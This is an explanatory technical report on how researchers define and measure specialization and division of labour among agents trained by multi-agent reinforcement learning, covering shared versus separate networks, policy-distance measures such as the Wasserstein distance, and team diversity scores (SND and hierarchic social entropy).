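# Measuring behavioural specialization and division of labour among trained agents

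## What it means for trained agents to specialize

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents by trial and error in a shared environment, often for a single reward that they all receive. The agents may be simulated robots, units in a video game or copies of a language model. They often start out alike and end up behaving differently: some gather while others deliver, or one goes ahead while another gives way. Researchers call this specialisation, division of labour or the emergence of roles. They have proposed metrics for it and training methods meant to produce it, but they do not all use the terms in the same sense. Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024) remark in *HyperMARL*, a paper on network designs for such teams, that specialisation "remains under-defined" in the field.

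### A kitchen with two agents

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked that has since become a common test environment. Two players share a small grid kitchen. To make and serve a soup, the players must put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, move the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup served earns both players 20 points, whoever did the work. At every time step, each player chooses one of six actions: moving in one of four directions, doing nothing, or "interact", whose effect depends on the tile in front of the player.

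These rules do not mention a cook or a server. *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports on pairs of agents trained in 3,200 variants of the kitchen. Even so, in some pairs one agent filled the pot while the other fetched bowls and served. In other pairs, both agents made whole soups side by side.

The kitchen is an instance of a general decision problem called a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process. At each time step the environment has a state, which includes where the agents stand, what they hold and what is in the pot. Agent *i* receives an observation *o<sub>i</sub>*, which may cover only part of that state. Its policy π<sub>i</sub>, usually a neural network, turns the observation into a probability distribution π<sub>i</sub>(*a* | *o<sub>i</sub>*) over actions, and the agent draws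 its action *a* from that distribution. The agents' combined actions, sometimes with an element of chance, determine the next state and the shared reward *r<sub>t</sub>*. Training adjusts the policies to raise the expected value of Σ γ<sup>t</sup> *r<sub>t</sub>*, the sum of rewards over time, where the factor γ (usually a little below 1) makes later rewards count for less. Most measurements in this field start from rollouts, which are recorded runs of the agents in their environment.

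Training optimizes only the team's total reward. A cook and a server who deliver ten soups earn exactly as much as two all-rounders who deliver ten soups at the same moments. If a division of labour appears, it does so either because it raised the reward or merely because it did not lower it, and one cannot tell which from the reward curve alone.

### One network or several

The designer has to decide whether the agents get separate networks or share one. With separate networks, each agent has its own weights and learns from its own experience, so the agents can diverge, but training is slow and takes a lot of computation. Under parameter sharing, all agents use one set of weights, which is trained on all of their experience. A common compromise is to keep the single network and add the agent's index to its input, so that it receives "agent 1" or "agent 2" along with the observation.

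In *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) call this compromise agent indication and prove that, in principle, it does not restrict the agents' behaviour. If no two agents can ever receive the same observation, each observation identifies its owner, and a single policy can act as that owner's policy would. If observations do overlap, replacing *o* with the pair (*o*, *i*) removes the overlap. One policy can therefore contain both the cook's behaviour and the server's.

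Without an index, and with nothing else to tell the agents apart, sharing has a hard limit. Tessera and colleagues show it with a game in which two players each choose between two actions and earn 1 if their choices differ, 0.5 if they match. Let both players follow one shared policy that picks the first action with probability α. The expected payoff is

0.5α² + 2α(1 − α) + 0.5(1 − α)² = 0.75 − (α − 0.5)²,

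which never exceeds 0.75. Two players with different policies can earn 1 every time.

Tessera and colleagues then trained small networks on repeated versions of two games for larger teams, one that rewards agents for choosing different actions and one that rewards them for choosing the same action. In both, the agents observe everyone's previous choices. The table gives average rewards over ten training runs; the maximum is 1.

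| | Reward for differing, 2 agents | Reward for differing, 16 agents | Reward for matching, 2 agents | Reward for matching, 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| One shared network | 0.50 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shared network with index | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

In the game that rewards differing, the shared network scored 1/2 and 1/16, which is what a team earns when all its members choose the same action. The index helped surprisingly little, given the proof that a suitable policy exists. Tessera and colleagues attribute the failure to conflicting gradients, in which a weight update that suits one agent undoes an update that suits another. When they gave the network only the index, without the observations, the conflict nearly vanished and the reward rose. So if a team with shared weights fails to form roles, roles may still be useful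 for the task, and training may have failed to find them.

Some designs are intermediate. *HyperMARL* uses a second network to generate each agent's weights, and *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (2021) sorts the agents into groups before training and shares weights only within each group.

### The same weights in different jobs

Agents with identical weights and no agent index can still do different work, because they rarely observe the same thing. A single kitchen policy might be "if the onions are close, fill the pot; if the serving area is close, serve". Two copies that start on opposite sides of the room would look like a cook and a server for the whole rollout.

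In *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning*, Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023) trained two identical robots to reach opposite ends of a narrow corridor, each starting at the other's goal. The corridor had room for only one robot except at two recesses in the middle, so one robot had to give way. A shared network, with no index to tell the robots apart, learned to choose which one gave way from their relative positions and velocities. It needed about 300 training iterations, compared with 20 for separate networks. Bettini and colleagues call such differences in behaviour between agents that share a policy "apparent" heterogeneity, and reserve "true" heterogeneity for agents whose policies respond differently to the same observation.

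The division of labour in the corridor was more than apparent, since one robot did wait while the other passed. But the split depended on the robots' observations, and it was fragile. On physical robots with noisy velocity estimates, the two robots with shared weights kept switching which one gave way, and only 5 of 10 runs finished within 60 seconds. The separately trained policies did as well as they had in simulation. The shared policy had no memory and the layout was symmetric, so the result does not show that shared weights are always this brittle.

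Whether agents count as specialized can depend on how specialization is measured. Copies of one network are identical when their policies are compared on the same observations, however different their jobs, but they may look like perfect specialists when one counts who did what in a rollout. If the network's input includes an agent index, the result of the policy comparison also depends on whether the analyst treats the index as part of the observation or as part of the agent. These problems apply to existing work such as *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes a single policy that learns from collective rewards to assign copies of itself to complementary roles.

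### Four claims about a team

To say that the kitchen agents have specialized can mean at least four things, and they need different evidence.

Specialization can mean simply that the agents would act differently given the same observation. This is behavioural diversity, and it includes differences that are not roles. For example, two agents that both do every task are diverse if they walk round a counter in opposite directions.

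Specialization can mean that each agent concentrates on some of the team's tasks, so that one does most of the pot-filling and the other most of the serving. This report uses the word in that sense from here on, unless a cited author means something else. Agents can specialize in this way even when they share a policy, as they do in the kitchen example. A role is a pattern of behaviour tied to a sub-task, which one or more agents can take up, although each role-learning method has its own definition.

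Division of labour also requires the split to be stable. The physical robots that kept trading places in the corridor had distinct jobs at any given moment but no lasting division between them. Researchers can choose how long a split must last. It might hold within one rollout or across many, and it might recur in every training run with a different agent becoming the cook each time.

Finally, specialization can mean functional differentiation, where the team depends on the differences between its agents. Testing for this requires changing the agents, for instance by replacing the server with a second copy of the cook, and measuring how the reward changes, because observation alone can't show whether the team depends on those differences.

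A team can depend on having two different policies without depending on which agent has which, and a definition of specialisation can easily miss this. Tessera and colleagues call an environment specialised if its best joint policy contains at least two distinct agent policies and if rearranging those policies among the agents does not raise the return. The second condition always holds for an optimal team, since no rearrangement can beat the best possible return. Their stricter version requires a rearrangement to lower the return, which excludes cases one would want to keep. In a symmetric kitchen, for example, the cook and the server could exchange policies without lowering the return, even though the team might fail with two cooks.

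In *Diversity and Specialization in Collaborative Swarm Systems* (2003), Li, Martinoli and Abu-Mostafa defined diversity as any difference among individuals, good or bad, and specialization as the part of diversity that improves the team's performance. Their simulated robots had to pull sticks out of the ground. Each stick was too long for one robot, so the robot that found it held on and waited for help. The robots differed only in how long they would wait. With four sticks and four or fewer robots, equally patient robots risk deadlock, with each holding a different stick; a mixture of patient and impatient robots avoids it. With five or six robots, at least one is always free to help. Measured specialization fell sharply once the robots outnumbered the sticks, while the curve for diversity was flatter and did not show the change clearly.

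The definition matches what most people mean by specialization, but it is harder to apply because the useful part of a team's diversity cannot be identified from the finished team alone. Li and colleagues therefore track diversity and performance throughout learning and correlate the two. They concede that the same final team could get different specialization scores depending on which learning algorithm produced it. Another problem is that diversity and performance may both rise during training without one causing the other.

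### Other sources of difference

Agents can differ for several reasons other than having useful roles. The most common is random initialization. Separate networks start from different random weights, and when several behaviours are equally good, the shared reward does not push the networks towards the same one. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2025) point out in *System Neural Diversity* that different weights need not produce different behaviour, but they can also produce harmful differences. In the game that rewards matching, for example, sixteen separate networks still behaved differently and received 0.07, close to the lowest possible payoff.

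Physical differences between agents can lead them to divide a task even when they share a policy. In another experiment, Bettini and colleagues rewarded two robots of unequal mass for the highest speed either reached, minus the energy both used. The best plan is for the heavy robot to stand still while the light one drives. A shared network achieved this, although it began by making both robots push. The lighter one gained speed faster, and the network could then distinguish them by their velocities. The resulting split was useful, but it came from the difference in mass, and the heavy robot sometimes moved when observations were noisy.

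Starting positions matter in a similar way. Asymmetric Advantages, one of the kitchens Carroll and colleagues designed, places one player better for loading onions and the other better for delivering soup. If an agent serves soup because it started beside the serving area, its role reflects the kitchen's layout and perhaps nothing it learned.

An idle agent is the easiest case to mistake for division of labour, because a worker and a bystander behave very differently and can still score well together. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained two small language models in that same layout, where each side has everything needed to make soup. One agent chose to load onions about 69% of the time and also handled the later steps, while the other chose to wait 72% of the time. Alone in the kitchen, the agents delivered 4 and 2 soups, so each had learned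 the whole task. Mao and Perrault interpret the result as high reward without cooperation. There were no hand-offs, but the team averaged 6.8 deliveries, more than either agent managed alone, so the agent that mostly waited may have contributed more than its share of waiting suggests.

The contrasting case was Forced Coordination, a layout in which a counter separates the agents and neither can complete a soup alone. The trained team delivered 7.57 soups on average there, and each agent alone delivered none. This shows that each agent needs a partner, but not yet that the team needs two different policies, because the counter already determines which agent can reach the onions and which can reach the pots.

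Training itself can also favour specialists. Mieczkowski and colleagues found that agents in larger state spaces tended to settle on specialist strategies even where all-rounders should in theory have been more efficient. They suggest that a narrow job is easier to learn when exploration is difficult. Such a team may well fail if someone removes the server, even though two all-rounders might have performed better from the start.

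Evidence on any reported role therefore has to show whether the team does worse when the difference between its agents is removed. It also has to show whether that difference comes from what the agents learned, or from the measure, the agents' bodies, the layout of the environment or chance events in training.

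## How the difference between two agents' policies is measured

An analyst can measure how differently two agents act by giving both policies the same observation and comparing the probabilities they assign to each action. Averaging this comparison over many observations gives the behavioural distance between the two agents. In a 2025 paper, Bettini and colleagues proposed the version of this distance that several later papers build on. They also introduced system neural diversity (SND), the mean distance over all pairs of agents in a team.

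Comparing the networks' weights would not work, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the outputs.

### From rollouts to a number

The procedure begins with rollouts. The team performs its task with its current policies, and the analyst stores what every agent observed at every time step. Each stored observation then goes to the networks of both agents under comparison, whichever agent originally received it. In the kitchen, for instance, the cook's network would receive the server's view of the room and return the actions the cook would favour in the server's place. Nobody carries these actions out. For a set *B* of |*B*| recorded time steps and a team of *n* agents, the distance between agents *i* and *j* is

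d(*i*, *j*) = (1 / *n*|*B*|) Σ<sub>t</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> W<sub>2</sub>(π<sub>i</sub>(*o*<sub>k</sub><sup>t</sup>), π<sub>j</sub>(*o*<sub>k</sub><sup>t</sup>)),

where *o*<sub>k</sub><sup>t</sup> is what agent *k* observed at time *t*, and W<sub>2</sub> is the 2-Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions.

The formula requires both agents to take the same kind of observation and choose from the same actions. *Graph-SND* (2026), a paper on computing the team score from fewer pairs of agents, notes that agents with different observations or actions would need some map to align those observations or actions, and does not cover that case.

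To picture the Wasserstein distance, imagine each distribution as a heap of sand spread over the possible actions. W<sub>2</sub> is the least effort needed to reshape one heap into the other, where effort is the square root of the average squared distance that the sand travels. Policies for continuous actions, such as velocities, usually output a normal (Gaussian) distribution with a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ. For two such distributions the least effort has an exact formula:

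W<sub>2</sub>² = ‖μ<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>2</sub>‖² + tr(Σ<sub>1</sub> + Σ<sub>2</sub> − 2(Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>1/2</sup> Σ<sub>1</sub> Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>1/2</sup>)<sup>1/2</sup>),

where tr, the trace, adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. The policies in the 2025 paper treat each dimension of the action as independent, which makes the covariance matrices diagonal. The formula then reduces to

W<sub>2</sub>² = Σ<sub>m</sub> [(μ<sub>1m</sub> − μ<sub>2m</sub>)² + (σ<sub>1m</sub> − σ<sub>2m</sub>)²],

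with one term for each action dimension *m* and σ for the standard deviation. This is the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of means and standard deviations. Two robots that intend to drive at speed 1, one east and one north, with equal spread, are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. If they head in opposite directions they are 2 apart. Two robots with the same intended velocity still have a positive distance if one explores more widely around it than the other.

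Some controllers squash the sampled action with tanh to keep it between −1 and 1. Büchi, Flageat and colleagues (2026), in *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the exact formula no longer applies after squashing, and that the distance before squashing is an upper bound on the distance after it. The bound can be very loose, since means of 3 and 5 are 2 apart before squashing but about 0.005 apart afterwards. Measuring the distance before squashing can therefore make two robots seem very different when both push at practically full power.

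### A test with a known answer

Bettini and colleagues tested the distance between policies on a task where they controlled which agents should differ. Four agents and the goals are placed at random positions on a plane. Each agent observes the positions of all the goals relative to itself and outputs a distribution over velocities. Its reward at each step is the reduction in distance to its own goal. The observation doesn't identify that goal, so each agent has to learn which one it is from its reward.

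Bettini and colleagues trained four separate networks in each of four set-ups, which differed in how many agents shared a goal. The table gives the mean distances over five random seeds, after 300 training iterations of 600 episodes each.

| Set-up | Pairs with the same goal | Pairs with different goals |
|---|---|---|
| Four goals, one per agent | none | 1.38 to 1.49 |
| Three goals, agents 1 and 2 share one | 0.15 | 1.33 to 1.44 |
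| Two goals, agents 1, 2 and 3 share one | 0.11 to 0.12 | 1.46 to 1.48 |
| One goal for all | 0.07 to 0.08 | none |

The distances recover the assignment of goals almost perfectly. The smaller distances indicate how far apart separately trained networks remain when they have learned the same job, which provides a baseline for judging whether a distance of 0.1 is meaningful. The larger distances varied more between seeds, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.35.

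The researchers assigned the jobs through separate rewards, so the experiment does not test whether a large distance identifies a role in a team with one shared reward. The result also depends on what they let each agent observe. If each agent had observed only its own goal, one policy, "go to the goal", would have worked for all four, and the distances between their policies could have been close to zero even though they drove to four different places.

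### Other ways to compare two distributions

W<sub>2</sub> is one of several candidates for the comparison at a single observation. For distributions *p* and *q* over a list of actions, the main alternatives are:

- Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), which measures how badly *q* predicts actions drawn from *p*;
- total variation, ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|, the share of probability on which the two disagree;
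- Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of *p* and of *q* from their midpoint (*p* + *q*)/2;
- Hellinger distance, √(½ Σ (√*p* − √*q*)²), which like total variation runs from 0 to 1.

For continuous actions, integrals replace the sums. The choice of divergence varies across the literature. Bettini and colleagues list earlier diversity measures based on total variation, symmetric KL divergence or Jensen-Shannon divergence.

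The choice between KL divergence and the Wasserstein distance W<sub>2</sub> matters most late in training, when policies tend to become more certain and their distributions narrow. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance Δ apart, the KL divergence is Δ²/(2σ²), which goes to infinity as σ goes to zero, while W<sub>2</sub> is Δ whatever the value of σ.

| Gap between means | Standard deviation | KL | Total variation | Hellinger | W<sub>2</sub> |
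|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 5,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.1 |

In the first four rows, the agents' intended actions do not move apart, but the KL divergence grows ten-thousandfold. A researcher who plotted the divergence during training could mistake the end of exploration for the emergence of roles. Total variation and Hellinger distance are bounded, but once they reach their maximum, they give the same value for a gap of 0.1 between intended actions as for a gap of 1. Jensen-Shannon divergence is also bounded, with a maximum of log 2.

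Unlike the other four measures, W<sub>2</sub> depends on the units of the action. Recording velocities in centimetres per second instead of metres per second multiplies every W<sub>2</sub> distance by 100. If an action combines a steering angle with a motor force, the units also determine how much each contributes. A distance of 1.4 in one environment therefore cannot be compared with 1.4 in another unless the actions have the same scale and meaning.

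### What the triangle inequality buys

A distance in the mathematical sense is never negative, is zero only between identical things, and is the same in both directions. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, d(*i*, *j*) ≤ d(*i*, *k*) + d(*k*, *j*), so the distance between two agents is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. The Wasserstein, total variation and Hellinger distances meet all these conditions, as does the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

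KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose three agents output normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0, 1 and 2. The KL divergence is 0.5 between neighbours but 2 between the outer two, which is twice the sum of the two steps. The symmetric form, which averages the two directions, gives the same results here because the divergence is equal in both directions.

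The triangle inequality lets an analyst bound the distance between two agents without measuring it. If each is within 0.1 of a third, they are within 0.2 of each other. This matters for algorithms that group agents by distance. *Measuring Policy Distance for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that partly merges the networks of agents closer than a threshold ε<sub>1</sub> and partly separates those of agents further apart than ε<sub>2</sub>. The algorithm requires ε<sub>2</sub> to be at least 2ε<sub>1</sub>. With a smaller ε<sub>2</sub>, two agents could both be close enough to a third to merge with it but far enough from each other to separate.

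### When actions have no order

The measures described so far suit velocities, where one action can lie between two others. The kitchen's six actions have no such order. Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three agents and five discrete actions, where agent A always takes action 1, B always takes action 4 and C always takes action 5.

If the distance between two actions is the difference between their numbers, all of A's probability has to move three places to match B's, and all of B's has to move one place to match C's, so the Wasserstein distances are 3 and 1. The Hellinger distance is 1 for both pairs, and KL would be infinite for both, because the agents in each pair have no action in common. The Wasserstein distance between A and B is three times that between B and C only because of how the actions are numbered. Exchanging the numbers of actions 1 and 5 would swap these two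 distances without changing what the agents do.

The problem comes from the distances assigned between actions, since the Wasserstein distance works with any sensible choice of them. One could set the distance between any two different actions to 1. The simplest form of the Wasserstein distance, which doesn't square these distances, then equals total variation, and the numbering of the actions no longer matters. But stepping north is then as far from stepping west as it is from putting an onion in the pot. A better choice of distances would have to reflect what the actions do, which depends on the situation.

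### Comparing learned codes

The remedy that Hu and colleagues propose is multi-agent policy distance, which translates action distributions into another space before comparing them. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress data and then restore it. The first network, the encoder, receives an observation *o* and an agent's action distribution π<sub>i</sub>(*a* | *o*), and outputs a normal distribution over a code *z*. The second, the decoder, receives a sample of *z* together with *o* and tries to reconstruct the action distribution. Training minimizes

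E<sub>z</sub>[D(reconstructed distribution, π<sub>i</sub>(*a* | *o*))] + KL(distribution of *z*, prior),

where D measures the reconstruction error and the prior is a fixed normal distribution that keeps the codes in a standard form. The distance between two agents is then the Wasserstein distance between their code distributions, accumulated over sampled observations. Since every agent's output becomes a normal distribution in the same space, the method can compare agents with different kinds of action. It can also handle different observations, by padding them to a common length.

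Hu and colleagues tested this with 15 agents in three colours, each of which had to move to the landmark of its own colour. Each agent had its own network, but all the networks started from identical weights. After 10,000 training steps, the measured distance between policies was less than 1.1 for agents of the same colour and more than 2.1 for agents of different colours. The pattern held when the researchers shuffled the order of the entries in the agents' observations. The autoencoder needed only 100 steps of data.

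The method separates the groups, but the encoder also affects the measured distances. Same-colour agents in the reported matrices were often 0.8 to 1.1 apart, close to half the distance between colours. In the goal-navigation test, agents with the same goal were about a tenth as far apart as agents with different goals. The tasks and training differ, so this comparison cannot show that the encoder created the extra distance. The extra distance could equally come from policies that still differed after 10,000 steps. One could check by freezing the policies, retraining the encoder from several random starts and measuring how much the distances change.

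The training objective is another reason for caution. It rewards codes from which the decoder can recover the action distribution, but it does not require similar behaviours to have nearby codes. The encoder has no information about the effects of actions, so it cannot learn that two differently numbered actions have the same effect. Hu and colleagues allow D to be a KL divergence, a squared error or a Wasserstein distance. A Wasserstein distance on action numbers would make the encoder's training depend on their arbitrary order.

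A second version, the customized policy distance, does take consequences into account. Its decoder predicts a feature chosen by the analyst instead of reconstructing the action distribution. For the coloured agents, Hu and colleagues used an agent's distance to a landmark one step later. When they used the same landmark for every agent, the policy distance between agents of different colours was about three times that between agents of the same colour. When they used the landmark of each agent's own colour, all the policy distances fell below 0.01. The same trained policies can therefore be correctly described as three groups of specialists or as 15 copies of one behaviour, depending on whether the analyst measures the agents' positions relative to a shared landmark or to their own.

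### Which observations to use

Bettini and colleagues first define the difference between two policies as an integral over all possible observations. This integral is impossible to compute and would include situations that no agent ever encounters. They therefore use observations from rollouts, reasoning that a policy may behave arbitrarily on inputs absent from its training. But they pool observations from all agents, so when agents have separate networks, a policy may still be evaluated on observations that only its teammates have encountered.

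Comparing two policies on observations that only one agent has received can inflate the distance between them. The following example is inferred from the formula, not taken from an experiment. Two robots work in separate rooms and never leave them. Each has learned to drive east at speed 1, which is the right behaviour in both rooms. Suppose each robot's network happens to output speed 0 on observations from the other room, which it has never received. If the action distributions are very narrow, the robots are 1 apart on observations from either room, so their behavioural distance is 1, although they do the same job in the same way. Now suppose that a tenth of the observations come from a shared hallway, where both robots drive east at speed 1. The distance falls only to 0.9, even though it is zero on the observations that both robots have received.

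The problem should be small in goal navigation, where random starting positions give every agent similar experience. It could be serious in a kitchen like Forced Coordination, where a counter keeps the two players apart. The measured distance between their policies would then combine what each agent learned to do in its own half with whatever its network happens to output for the other half.

Reporting the distance separately for observations that both agents have encountered would help, but the agents may have none in common, in which case we cannot tell from the data how they would differ in the same situation. Using a different set of observations for each pair can also break the triangle inequality, which the average distance is guaranteed to satisfy only if all pairs are compared on the same set.

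Averaging can also hide differences. If two agents differ by 2 on one time step in a hundred and agree on the rest, their distance is 0.02, well below the distance measured between separately trained agents with the same goal. Yet that one step might decide which robot enters a narrow corridor first. Büchi and colleagues prove that the averaged distance is a pseudometric, meaning that two different policies can be at distance zero if they differ only on observations outside the sample.

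Büchi and colleagues raise another difficulty, for teams whose agents can change policy during a rollout. Suppose two agents use policies *a* and *b* and exchange them halfway through. Averaged over the whole rollout, each agent follows the same half-and-half mixture, so comparing the averages gives a difference of zero even though the agents differed at every moment. Measuring at each time step avoids this, but the result then describes the behaviours present in the team at that moment, not a lasting difference between two agents. Büchi and colleagues accept this and propose a measure, neural manifold diversity, that compares a collection of behaviours regardless of which agent carries them out.

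### Different actions with the same effect

Even on well-chosen observations, different actions can have the same effect. When a kitchen agent faces a blank wall, for example, the kitchen stays the same whether the agent presses "interact" or does nothing. If one agent presses "interact" and another does nothing, an action-based distance would still put them as far apart as possible at that moment. Büchi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own measure and suggest extending it to the states that agents visit.

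*Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (2023), which concerns finding several distinct solutions to one task, argues that measures based on how often agents visit each state can ignore how far apart those states are. Such a measure may treat two agents in neighbouring squares the same as two at opposite ends of a room, because neither pair shares a square. The paper proposes using an explicit distance between states. This is the same correction that Wasserstein distance makes for velocities, and somebody must again decide which differences matter.

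### Bodies, senses and goals

A policy distance also misses differences between agents outside their policies. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible differences between agents into five types, each tied to one function in the mathematical model of the task. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Type of heterogeneity | Function that differs | Example |
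|---|---|---|
| Observation | From the state of the world to what the agent observes | One robot has a camera, the other only touch sensors |
| Response transition | From the state and everyone's actions to the agent's own next state | One robot has a lower top speed |
| Effect transition | From the agent's state and action to changes in everything else | One robot pushes nearby objects away, the other attracts them |
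| Objective | From states and actions to the agent's reward | The robots earn rewards at different landmarks |
| Policy | From the agent's observation to its action | One robot waits at the corridor, the other enters |

The distance has the same form for all five. If *F*<sub>i</sub> is agent *i*'s version of the function and *x* its input, then

d<sup>F</sup>(*i*, *j*) = ∫ D[*F*<sub>i</sub>(· | *x*), *F*<sub>j</sub>(· | *x*)] *p*(*x*) d*x*,

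where D is a distance between distributions (they use Wasserstein) and *p*(*x*) is how often the input *x* occurs. With the policy as *F* and the observation as *x*, this is a behavioural distance that gives common situations more weight than rare ones. Bettini and colleagues' average over rollouts already does this in practice, although their integral does not. Weighting does not solve the problem of the two rooms, because an observation can be common for the team and still unknown to one of the agents. In addition, Hu and colleagues draw their sample from the whole of training, so the result may include situations that the finished team no longer enters.

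The classification helps identify possible sources of a division of labour. The heavy and light robots described earlier, which shared one network, have a policy distance of zero but differ in their response transitions. The categories can overlap, however. Under the paper's definition, agents are also heterogeneous in policy if their sets of possible observations or actions differ, so a difference in sensors can be a difference in policy.

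To test the distances, Hu and colleagues built a task in which two groups of two agents move to landmarks, and gave the groups different observation orders, top speeds, forces on nearby objects or goals. Each distance detected the property the researchers had changed. They also defined a combined measure, the meta-transition distance, which compares how an agent's state and action lead to its next state, next observation and reward. This measure stayed consistent whether the agents shared all their parameters or none, and it distinguished the groups earlier in training than the policy distance did. This would be expected if it responds to differences already present in the environment, which take time to appear in the policies.

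The results on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of combat scenarios with a separate agent for each unit, are harder to interpret. The combined distances often did not match the unit types on two easier maps, but matched them closely on two harder ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that heterogeneity depends on both the agents' built-in abilities and how they interact with their environment. But each hard map gives the trained team the same units as one of the easy maps. One pair has three Stalkers and five Zealots, and the other has two Marauders, seven Marines and a Medivac. The units' abilities therefore cannot explain the change, which must come from the opponents, the situations sampled in training or the learned encoder. So the measure is meant to capture what the environment gives the agents, but it also depends on what they did in it.

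The paper also reports that identical units developed differences through interaction, and interprets these as a division into roles. An appendix to the 2025 preprint of *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives a reason to doubt how much the distances alone can support this interpretation. The encoder for the combined measure receives the agent's identity number, so it can assign different codes to two agents that are the same in every respect. Hu and colleagues reply that the resulting distances were small in their tests. A convincing case that identical combat units took on different roles would still need to compare their measured distances with those between agents known to be interchangeable.

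## From pairwise distances to one score for the team

A team of four agents has six pairwise distances, and a team of 100 has 4,950. That is too many to plot over the course of training or to compare between experiments, so researchers condense the table of distances, called the distance matrix, into one score for the team. They have several ways to do this, which can rank the same two teams in opposite orders even when they use the same distances.

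### A mean and an entropy

For *n* agents with behavioural distances d(*i*, *j*), the formula that Bettini and colleagues give for system neural diversity (SND) is

SND = 2 / (*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ<sub>i<j</sub> d(*i*, *j*).

SND is the expected distance between two different agents picked at random from the team. It is zero when all agents act alike on the sampled observations, and its upper limit depends on the range of possible actions. It was modelled on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality.

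An older score, hierarchic social entropy (HSE), starts from groups instead of pairs. Balch (2000), in *Hierarchic Social Entropy*, first considers robots that fall into clear-cut classes. If class *c* contains a share *p<sub>c</sub>* of the team, the entropy of the classes, in bits, is

H = −Σ *p<sub>c</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>c</sub>*.

Entropy is 0 bits for a single class and log<sub>2</sub> *M* bits for *M* equally large classes. Four robots in two pairs have an entropy of 1 bit, while a 3:1 split has 0.81 bits. Balch chose entropy partly because the entropy of a team made of smaller teams equals the entropy of the split between the sub-teams plus the weighted average of the entropies inside them. Claude Shannon had proved that entropy is the only measure with this property that also varies continuously with the classes' shares and rises with the number of equal classes.

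Entropy alone ignores how far apart the classes are. It also requires somebody to decide how different two robots must be before they count as different. HSE avoids that decision by using every possible threshold. At threshold *h*, a cluster is a group in which no two agents are more than *h* apart and which no further agent could join without breaking that rule. At *h* = 0 every distinct behaviour has its own cluster. As *h* rises the clusters merge, until *h* reaches the largest distance in the team and everyone belongs to one cluster. With H(*h*) for the entropy at threshold *h*,

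HSE = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> H(*h*) d*h*,

which is the area under the curve of entropy against threshold.

Suppose two agents are 1 apart and a third is 2 away from both. Below a threshold of 1 there are three clusters, with an entropy of 1.585 bits. Between 1 and 2 the first two agents form one cluster and the entropy is 0.918. Above 2 the entropy is zero. HSE is therefore 1.585 + 0.918 = 2.50. If the third agent moves out to a distance of 4, the range of thresholds with two clusters becomes three times as long and HSE rises to 4.34. Balch works through the same example but gets 2.40 and 4.02, because the calculation uses 0.811, the entropy of a 3:1 split, instead of 0.918, the entropy of a 2:1 split. The error doesn't change the conclusion that the second team is more diverse. SND is 1.67 for the first team and 3 for the second.

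### What happens when agents join

When two agents are at distance *x* and a third is added at distance *x* from both, SND stays at *x* because it is the mean of the pairwise distances, which are all equal. HSE rises from *x* to 1.585*x*, and for *n* equally distant agents it is *x* log<sub>2</sub> *n*. SND is therefore unsuitable for measuring how many distinct behaviours a team has, since eight specialists and two specialists can get the same score. HSE is hard to use for comparing how widely behaviour is spread in teams of different sizes, because it depends on both the spread and the number of agents.

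The two scores also respond differently to copies. Divide *n* agents equally among *n<sub>c</sub>* clusters, with distance 0 inside a cluster and *x* between clusters. Pick one agent. Of the other *n* − 1 agents, *n* − *n*/*n<sub>c</sub>* belong to different clusters, so the expected distance to a random teammate is

SND = *x*(*n* − *n*/*n<sub>c</sub>*) / (*n* − 1) = *x* × *n*(*n<sub>c</sub>* − 1) / (*n<sub>c</sub>*(*n* − 1)).

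For a fixed number of clusters, *n*/(*n* − 1) shrinks as *n* grows, so SND falls as more agents share each behaviour. HSE is *x* log<sub>2</sub> *n<sub>c</sub>* regardless of team size.

Bettini and colleagues tested both properties on the goal-navigation task described earlier. They ran one series in which every agent had its own goal and another in which each half of the team shared a goal. The table gives means over four seeds for the first series and six for the second. The formula column uses *x* = 1.49, the distance in the two-agent team.

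| Agents | SND, separate goals | HSE, separate goals | SND, two goals | SND by formula, two goals | HSE, two goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| 4 | 1.43 | 3.17 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.65 |
| 6 | 1.42 | 4.32 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 1.76 |
| 8 | 1.43 | 5.21 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 1.91 |

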